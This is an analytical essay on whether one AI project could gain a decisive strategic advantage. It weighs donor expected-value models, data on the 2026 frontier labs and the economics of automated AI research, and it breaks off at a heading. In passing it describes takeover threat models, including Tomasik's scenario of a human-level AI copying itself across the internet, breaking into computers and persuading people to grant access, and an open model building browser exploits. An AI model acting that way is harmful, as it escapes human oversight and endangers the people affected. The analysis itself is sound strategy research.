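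But public attention can grow faster than he assumed. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing future suffering, gives an example in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). In May 2014 he guessed that awareness of AI risk might build up gradually or might surge after a single shock. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that year, and Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates joined the discussion. By February 2015 almost every major news outlet had run at least an article or two on it, far sooner than Tomasik had imagined.

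Attention is only an early stage of the process Yudkowsky described, and people who want a law or a treaty still have to overcome opponents. A small political effort alongside the technical work from the start would have made the later switch much easier.

### How likely a first mover has to be

Whether to fund one team or broad coordination depends on how likely a first-mover effect is, and on how much good each option does with and without that effect. The invented figures below show the value of spending the same sum on each option, on a scale where 1.0 is the best result.

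| | First-mover world | Any other world |
|---|---|---|
| Work of one safety team | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Broad coordination | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Let *p* be the probability of a first-mover world. The expected value of the team's work is

1.0*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.8*p*,

and that of coordination is

0.1*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.7*p*.

The two are equal when 1.5*p* = 0.6, so the team is the better choice if *p* is above 0.4. A donor can therefore favor the team even while thinking that a first-mover effect will probably not occur.

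Estimates from opposite sides of the debate can lie close to such a threshold. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. At that probability, coordination comes out ahead by only 0.57 to 0.47. The comparison is loose because a fast takeoff is not quite the same as a first-mover effect, but it shows that people with very different views of the future can nearly agree on where the next dollar should go.

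The payoff of 1.0 assumes that the team can either build the first AI itself or influence the people who do. If it probably cannot, and its payoff in the first-mover world falls to 0.3, the expected value of its work is only 0.2 + 0.1*p*, and the threshold rises to 0.75. Other changes have smaller effects, as the next table shows. Each row changes one of the original figures.

| Change | Team's work is better if *p* is above |
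|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Technical work is useless in a slow world (0.2 becomes 0) | 0.47 |
| Technical work is quite useful there (0.2 becomes 0.5) | 0.25 |
| A late switch recovers half the value of coordination (0.2 becomes 0.6) | 0.18 |
| The team is unlikely to reach the first project (1.0 becomes 0.3) | 0.75 |

Yudkowsky's hedge has a large effect if both parts of it hold. A donor who trusts the late switch can back the team even if the probability of a first-mover effect is only one in five, but one who doubts that the team will ever get near the first project should want strong evidence of that effect before funding the team.

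One reason for that doubt is that governments might step in. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* predicts that powerful militaries would not leave AI research in private hands indefinitely, and that the US military would at some point confiscate a leading project from a company such as Google. The post allows exceptions, such as an unexpected foom before anyone realises what is coming, or private developers who stay hidden for long enough.

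If that is right, the payoff and the probability are linked. A small team is most likely to be first if the takeoff surprises everyone, and unlikely to be first in a long, expensive and visible race, even one that ends with a single winner. Anyone who expects a visible race should therefore use a figure closer to 0.3 than to 1.0.

The calculation treats the choice as all or nothing. In practice, each extra dollar does less good as a field gets more funding, so a donor with a lot of money would probably split it between the two.

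### The argument from leverage

A donor could still back the team at a much lower probability by arguing from leverage. On this argument, people should prepare for the scenario where their effort makes the most difference, even if another is more likely.

Take the simplest case, in which one action helps only in a first-mover world and another helps only in a slow one. If the first-mover action does *r* times as much good in its own world, it is the better choice whenever

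*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*).

Salamon guessed in 2009 that safety work might be about ten times less valuable in a soft takeoff. A first-mover world would need a probability of only about 9 per cent if *r* is 10, and about one in a thousand if *r* is 1,000.

Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests why *r* might be large. He thought that even if AI progressed slowly, thinking about AI policy well ahead of time would be valuable, but not astronomically more valuable than other projects, partly because society would take up the work as the subject became prominent. In a sudden takeoff, society would not have time to do this and would have to rely solely on what a few people had prepared in advance.

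The estimates of *r* and *p* depend on the same beliefs, so anyone who doubts that a small project could outgrow the whole world should also doubt that a donation to a small project could decide the world's future. If the team has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the first project, the leverage *r* falls from 10 to 3 and the threshold for *p* rises from 9 to 25 per cent.

UberTool, the imaginary company from the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, is a financial example of this difficulty. Its possible gains are so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify an investment, but an investor still needs some evidence that it has that chance. Without that requirement, the argument from leverage would justify almost any scheme whose promoters promise to decide the whole future.

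### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson returned to the subject in 2017 and argued that if a local explosion is unlikely, work on AI risk now has much less social value. He began with organisations such as firms, cities and nations, which are more powerful than most individuals and, in his view, smarter, yet remain largely under control. The people who run them have good reason to do it well, because if they fail they lose their own resources and face lawsuits and retaliation. Outsiders rely on law, competition, social norms and politics, and rarely need to inspect or approve an organisation's internal decisions. Smaller organisations survive alongside larger ones, usually without being absorbed by force.

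He saw no clear reason why these methods would not also work for organisations that use advanced AI. He admitted that they sometimes fail, and gave wars, revolutions, theft and lies as examples. But people know little about what future AI systems will look like, so he thought it better to wait and deal with most problems as they appear.

A local explosion would be an exception. If a small team and its AI became better than the rest of the world combined at one key task, such as stealing resources or improving the AI further, law and competition might be too weak to restrain them. Safety would then depend on the AI's initial design. Hanson again distinguished this from fast growth across the whole economy, which would not be enough to cause it.

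He recognised one other motive for concern, the wish to keep all future generations under the tight control of the present one. He thought that problem very hard and was not convinced it was worth solving, since every generation has gradually lost control of the world to the next.

In the invented table, a low *p* reduces the expected value of the team's work but increases that of coordination. To reach his conclusion, Hanson therefore has to claim both that *p* is low and that 0.8 is far too high a value for coordination, because ordinary institutions will manage AI without special effort. Most replies to him concern the second claim.

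Hanson's point about incentives is the easiest to challenge. A company that loses control of its AI cannot lose more than it owns. If it is worth $10 billion and its AI could do $10 trillion of damage, the company bears at most a thousandth of the loss. Governments regulate nuclear power stations partly for this reason, so the argument for regulation applies even without a risk that an AI will take over the world. Hanson could answer that liability law and insurance can deal with such cases, but somebody would still have to write the rules before the accident.

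Tomasik, whose Center on Long-Term Risk essay predates Hanson's article, described how humans could lose control of AI without a local intelligence explosion. An AI of about human level might become a popular software product and spread copies of itself across the internet. It might then break into other computers or persuade people to give it access to important systems. Tomasik found this kind of takeover more plausible than one by a rapidly self-improving superintelligence. He also expected that even in a soft takeoff, humans would eventually be unable to keep up with the speed of AI thinking and would have to hand control to faster minds. How that handover goes could matter as much as the design of the first AI.

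Waiting also has a drawback if the work takes a long time, as Yudkowsky argued with his ten-year rule. A researcher who begins to train only when dangerous systems exist will not be ready for them, even though Hanson is right that people learn more from existing systems than from imaginary ones. This argument for starting early is strongest for skills and institutions that take years to build, and much weaker for detailed designs, which might fit the wrong kind of AI.

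In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander argued that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should concentrate on technical details in advance and the more they should build the capacity to steer governments and companies. In a slow takeoff, he wrote, the danger would become obvious before it became extreme. People could test AIs slightly below human level and involve governments, and they would not have to get every detail right in advance. But economic and political competition among many parties would determine most of the outcome, with "no real locus of control". In a fast takeoff, the theory would have to be ready beforehand, with no chance for trial and error, but whoever had the first AI would control the process and could do everything right without lobbying a government.

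Tomasik asked a similar question about control of AI rather than the speed of takeoff. If a few developers will decide the outcome, altruists should try to influence a core group of AI experts, or their military and corporate leaders. If society as a whole will shape AI, governance and non-technical thinkers matter more. His version has an advantage over Alexander's because a slow takeoff can still leave one project in charge, and that project's leaders would then be the right people to influence.

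Neither version shows how much technical research is worth if takeoff is gradual. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff but spent much of his career on technical safety. Even in Yudkowsky's majoritarian scenario, researchers copy one another's successes, so somebody has to find a method worth copying. In a first-mover world, that method may be slow and costly if one careful team can use it in time, but in a gradual takeoff it has to be cheap enough for competing companies to adopt, including reluctant ones.

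## What happened instead: several frontier labs, open weights and gradual gains

By late 2026 several competing companies were building the most capable AI systems, and no single project had pulled ahead of the rest of the world. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were the leading frontier labs, companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Meta, xAI and a few Chinese companies were some months behind. This record bears on the single-project assumption's claims about speed, locality and small origins. It provides little evidence about dominance, because no lab has tried to stop or overrule everyone else.

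### Who leads, and for how long

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, ranks AI models by its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A statistical model estimates each AI's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. An AI scores highly by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable AIs do badly on it. Epoch can therefore compare two AI models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.

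OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader up to June 2026. Since then, the median leader has held the top spot for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026) notes that GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead at launch, but also that competition has since become much fiercer.

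The count overstates how often the leading company changed, because Epoch counts each model separately and a lab's new model often replaces its own earlier one. OpenAI led without a break from September 2024 to March 2025, first with o1-mini and then with o1. It led again from April to November 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn. Each lead lasted more than six months. Epoch also treats any rise in the score as a change of leader, even if the difference is not statistically significant.

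A lab can hold the top score for seven months with a lead of less than seven months over its nearest rival. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 matched it 12 weeks later, after OpenAI had released o3-pro. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5's score 15 weeks after GPT-5 came out. These cases suggest that the nearest rival was about three months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is about 1.7 times as capable as that rival by the formula 2^(*L*/*D*).

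By mid-2026 the top two labs were practically level. The table gives Epoch's scores for one recent model from each of nine labs.

| Lab | Model | Released in 2026 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 155.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May | 153.2 |
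| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June | 152.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | 149.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April | 148.9 |

The top two scores differ by 0.3 points, which is too little to show which is ahead because each score is uncertain by about 11 points. The gap between countries is clearer. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

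Several labs were still competing for the lead in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 also beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. But Anthropic's own results put Carbon ahead on one automation benchmark, so which model leads depends partly on the task.

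Bostrom had suggested that a single missing insight might put one project far ahead of the rest. The closest thing to such an insight in recent years is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Anthropic had a reasoning model by February 2025, and Google's took the lead in March, ending OpenAI's lead after about six months.

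### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer can also publish a model's trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. If these open-weight models stay close behind the best ones, even a lab that guards its own work cannot keep a given level of capability to itself for long.

In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson measured the gap between open-weight models and the best models of any kind for Epoch AI. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must have the higher score outright. The average difference in score was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the recent rate.

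An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the gap has not been closing on this measure. The gap may also be wider than it looks, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar lag in hacking skills, the only area it tested. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2 came out. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. One of these attacks has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured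 lags of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so open models were catching up. But it warned that open models might not repeat the unusually large gains that two closed models had made in April 2026.

Even a model behind the frontier can do serious damage. Bogaart and her colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3, a later open model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, with no human help. It derived the attacks from published security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model failed against Chrome.

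### Steady trends and sudden jumps

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about speed without an agreed way to measure it. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, now offers a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the value for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the last from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

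| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (test date) | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon METR measures grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling every four and a half months. That is faster than most technologies improve, but far slower than the weekly doublings that would turn a small lead into a huge one. The figures are approximate because METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the values of recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series cannot show whether progress has sped up since the spring of 2026.

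Epoch's index has no such ceiling. The best score has risen along a nearly straight line since September 2024. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024, and reports that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent that October. Fable 5.2 may be the start of another acceleration, though Bogaart and her colleagues call it "just one data point". At 14 points a year, the record would have risen from GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3 in April 2026 to about 169 in early November. Fable 5.2 scored 5 points more than that, equivalent to about four extra months of progress.

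Scores on single benchmarks have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation later reported scores of 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September, less than six months after the release. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with supporting software that included features designed by OpenAI, but only its 62.7 per cent score is comparable with the earlier models' scores.

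A steady rise in ability can produce a jump like this. Suppose that the chance of solving a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*C* − *H*)/2)),

where *C* is the model's capability and *H* is the difficulty of the task, both on a scale like Epoch's. The 2 is invented for the example and sets how sharply success depends on capability. If *C* rises by 14 points a year, a model that starts 7 points below the difficulty solves 3 per cent of such tasks. Six months later it solves 50 per cent, and after a year 97 per cent. Designers of new benchmarks also look for tasks that current AIs fail, so many benchmarks start near the bottom of this curve. An index that averages dozens of them is smoother because they rise at different times.

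Whether progress was gradual therefore depends on the measure. Over the same period, ECI rose linearly while the time horizon rose exponentially, for much the same models. Christiano's test uses world output, which has not doubled in one year or in four, so nobody can apply it yet.

The single-project assumption depends less on average capability than on the particular skill that would let a project win. If that skill is AI research or hacking, it could arrive quickly while the index's trend barely changes. AISI has seen something like this in both software and hacking tasks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on software tasks that take a human an hour rose from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI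 could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too.

But more than one lab made these jumps. The two models that surprised AISI in April 2026 were Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mathematics may be another example. In *AI #196*, from November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz described a rapid series of AI proofs from Anthropic, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He added that Google had begun producing proofs too, and that OpenAI had published solutions to hundreds of problems the month before. If the claims hold up, at least three labs reached a new level in mathematics within about two months.

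### What it costs to compete

Yudkowsky thought a small pool of programmers would be enough to teach an AI, and Bostrom thought AI research needed only a personal computer. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in combined capital spending for that year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. That sum covers all their businesses rather than a single AI project, but it is about 7,250 times the $100 million that Yudkowsky had imagined raising for a local project, and more than a million times the Singularity Institute's yearly budget in 2011.

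Much of the difference comes from hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with as much combined computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s. Bogaart and her colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

Epoch speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At one operation per step, the 2-gigahertz processor in Yudkowsky's example would need about a billion years to do that many. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer of the day could probably run a mind about as smart as a human. Training a mind takes far more computing than running it, so the guess may still prove right about a finished design, but it was a poor guide to who would be able to build one.

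Labs that follow the leader can match its earlier results with less computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro roughly matched GPT-5's score eight months later, with about a seventh of the estimated training computation. That is still around 10²⁵ operations, far more than a handful of people could pay for with donations.

The expense also makes secrecy harder. Unlike Hanson's imaginary UberTool, frontier labs sell access to their improvements, and the income helps pay for the next model. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #190*. A lab that hid its best work for two years would have to give up much of its income or find investors willing to replace it.

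A small team could still matter inside a large company, where a few researchers may have the idea that their colleagues then scale up. But the project that reaches AGI would be the company as a whole, with its chips and customers.

### How the predictions of 2008 turned out

The 2023 post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* used 15 years of evidence to test selected predictions from the collected debate. For each one, it considered whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised by events.

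| Question | Who did better, according to the post |
|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Will AI arrive before brain emulations? | Yudkowsky, who said yes |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Will an improvement to one AI project help others? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who said no |
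| Can AI do without accumulated human knowledge? | Too unclear to score |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Unclear, leaning towards Hanson, who said no |

The author put Hanson slightly ahead overall. His lead is larger on questions that bear on locality. Yudkowsky had argued that AI projects used such different designs that improvements would stay where they were made. Instead, developers converged on neural networks, and mostly on one design, the transformer. An improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text, whichever company finds it.

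The post and its comments compare growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. Between 2012 and 2020, the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 44 over the same years. One critic objected that even this figure overstated the general gain from algorithms.

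Other readers disputed the scores. One pointed out that companies usually train new language models from scratch, and that two such models cannot simply exchange what they know. Others replied that developers can train one model on another's output. The first reader may be right that AIs have trouble merging their knowledge, but rivals can still catch up if human researchers carry ideas between companies.

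Another reader argued that algorithms had been the real bottleneck. He thought that researchers in 2008 would have made rapid progress on the computers they had if they had been given the 2017 paper on transformers, and that modern chips without the paper would have helped them much less. The post's author replied that he knew of nothing important that had worked without large amounts of computing. The two positions are partly compatible, since a good idea may be necessary, but once it is public, the projects with the most chips can get the most out of it.

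In a written discussion with Tallinn in 2021, Yudkowsky said that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier in the 2010s than he had argued to Hanson. He thought reality had turned out more extreme than his own position, and further from Hanson's. The post agreed that a fairly simple network can now do a surprising range of tasks, but found no clear prediction of this by Yudkowsky in the debate.

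Even if Yudkowsky deserves the credit, the success of deep learning supports only part of his view. It makes a fast rise to general intelligence more believable than it was in 2008. But the method that scaled was available to every lab, so it gave none of them a lasting lead. Another commenter similarly credited Yudkowsky with foreseeing the early arrival of very general AI, and Hanson with foreseeing the importance of computing power, capital and large projects that sell their output.

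### Unreleased models and the untested part

All these comparisons rely mainly on models that companies have released or let others test. As Epoch acknowledges, leading labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers in November 2026. The same month, a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model reportedly proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*).

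Delays of this kind hide a lead only if they differ between labs. Suppose two labs release equally good models on the same day, but one finished training a month ago and the other seven months ago. The public would see a tie, although the second lab was six months ahead. To see the lead, outsiders would need to know when each lab finished training.

A lead of a few months may also matter more for some skills than for others. In December 2026, thezvi's *AI #197* discussed recent advances in code-breaking and warned that future AI discoveries could have terrifying consequences, especially if American closed models did not have a large lead. Close competition so far does not rule out Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example, which needed a lead of only hours.

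No one has observed a takeoff from roughly human ability across the board to far beyond it. Steady progress below Yudkowsky's threshold for self-sustaining improvement is compatible with his theory, but it changes the conditions under which a takeoff would begin. Several rich labs now seem likely to approach the threshold within months of one another, which makes it harder for one to pull far ahead of the others.

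Whether one lab could still pull far ahead of the others depends mostly on how fast AI improves, including through AI systems that do AI research. If capability doubles about every four months, a three-month lead makes a lab about 1.7 times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubled every week, the same lead would make the lab about 8,000 times as capable.

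## Whether automated AI research could still produce one decisive project

People still did most of the research behind the AI systems of 2026, so a defender of the single-project assumption can argue that it was premature rather than wrong. Once AI systems do the research themselves, progress could become so fast that a lead of a few weeks grows into a decisive strategic advantage.

This argument does not need a program that rewrites its own code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the feedback can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres, as long as the improvements from one round help to produce the next. The argument has four premises:

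- One lab automates its research before the others do.
- Returns to research are high enough that each improvement comes faster than the last.
- Rivals cannot copy, steal or rediscover the gains in time.
- The leader turns its capability into power before anyone else reacts.

All four premises have to hold. If each had a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be about 41 per cent, so moderate disagreements about the premises lead to very different conclusions.

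### How much of the research AI already does

Many of the public figures on automated AI research come from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design its own successor and that this outcome is "not inevitable". Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, but Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

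In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of its own research, in which Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, which is a reason to distrust the 26 per cent figure. A constant bias would not explain so steep a rise, but nobody outside the company has checked the ratings.

Leading a quarter of the work has not made the work much faster. In its August risk report, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relates, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but probably not twofold. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, likewise reported no sustained twofold speed-up. These figures fit together because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

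1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If an AI does half of a job ten times faster, the whole job gets only 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this kind of limit at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects further figures released by the labs. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Both companies are therefore automating their research at the same time, and the first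 to finish may be only weeks or months ahead.

More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on automated AI research in September 2026. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark know the work from the inside, but their employers are trying to build such systems and benefit if investors believe they will succeed.

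### Whether each improvement speeds up the next

Cunningham and his co-authors, most of them economists, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be. They defined a self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps getting faster even if labs hire no more people and add no more computing power. It occurs if

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

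They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They set the capability gained from better algorithms at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's capabilities index. Nobody has a good measurement of the remaining quantity, which is how much each additional point adds to research effort. For the product of the three to exceed 1, each point has to add at least 15 per cent, so that the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency roughly double research effort too. If each point adds less than that, the next doubling will take longer than the last.

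As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The researchers spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. They thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4 per cent per point.

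They concluded that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be strengthening. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, each would have added 19 per cent, and the condition would already hold. Two of the authors commented in a note for METR (2026) that their calibration was very loose and they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), reviewers of an earlier Anthropic risk report warned that such staff surveys are hard to calibrate, but they also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI takes over all the research.

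Even feedback that crosses the threshold could soon weaken. Automated researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A lab that gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips would have many ideas waiting to be tested. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report for Epoch AI in which Phil Trammell, a co-author of the economics paper, argues that limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay an explosion even after AI has automated the work. If one experiment depends on the result of another, adding researchers does not allow a lab to run both at once.

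AI may also improve only some parts of the process. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the computing in a training run. If AI eliminates the computing needed for one step, the run still needs half as much computing as before, and progress slows again until AI can improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They add that many improvements to algorithms help only in larger training runs, so a lab with a fixed number of chips might find better methods that it cannot fully use. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects friction of this kind to keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

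The experts and forecasters METR surveyed in August 2025 thought a great acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8 per cent. The survey predates most of the evidence from inside the labs.

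If an intelligence explosion happens, the source of the growth will affect how many people share it. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three cases. In a software explosion, better software is enough to keep progress accelerating. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also has to design better chips. In a full-stack explosion, it has to improve chip production as well, including the factories.

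AI will probably automate software research first, because training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, whereas a full-stack explosion would involve many industries and countries. The case for a single decisive project therefore depends mainly on software improving a great deal without much new hardware. The most serious objection to that possibility is that software research needs experiments.

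### Whether a lead lasts when everyone speeds up

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) made the best-known argument that a gradual takeoff could still have one winner. He began with Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Even in that case, he gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project would become able to dominate the world, whether or not it chose to.

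His argument starts from his belief that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. New warships, for example, repeatedly made entire older fleets obsolete. If technology moves 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should give as large an advantage as a 30-year lead did then, and at 100 times faster, 0.3 years should be enough. Leading labs could "go quiet", keeping their discoveries secret and living on money from investors or governments. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much as research, because companies would still consist of people. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States.

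The nearest rival has recently been about three months behind the leader, close to the lower end of Kokotajlo's range. But he later withdrew a key step in his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 30 a month, the rival is three months behind. If the rival begins to find 300 a month, the same 90 ideas put it only nine days behind.

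This mistake also matters for the lead ratio 2^(*L*/*D*), which grows only if the lead *L* shrinks more slowly than the doubling time *D*. The ratio depends at least as much on how much labs share as on how fast research speeds up. For example, automated research might cut the doubling time from four months to one week. If each lab keeps its discoveries secret and speeds up only when its own AI is good enough, a rival three months behind stays three months behind, and the ratio rises into the thousands. If the discoveries are public, all labs speed up together, the lead shrinks to about five days, and the ratio does not change.

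At present, labs spread much of their AI capability by selling access to it. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5 per cent of all public code submissions on GitHub. Rival labs and their suppliers can buy such tools too. A lab that stopped selling its best research system would lose some of the income that pays for its chips.

Theft could also be more useful to a rival than it was in the 1940s. The Soviet Union had plans for a bomb but still needed uranium, reactors and factories. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. The thief would fall behind again if the leader kept improving, so a single theft would not be enough in a very fast takeoff, but it could still give a rival its own automated researchers when they matter most.

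Rivals might also pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo doubted that they would succeed, because AI research depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. This reason is weaker if AI does the research, since companies could exchange models and results without moving staff. He also pointed out that a successful coalition would itself be one project with a decisive advantage, though many more people would have a say in how to use it.

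After correcting himself, Kokotajlo still thought a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gave no derivation of that figure. He had shown that a project with access to everyone's public ideas as well as its own secret ones need not out-research the rest of the world combined. But the more progress comes from public ideas, the faster the project's lead in time shrinks.

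### Whether capability turns into power

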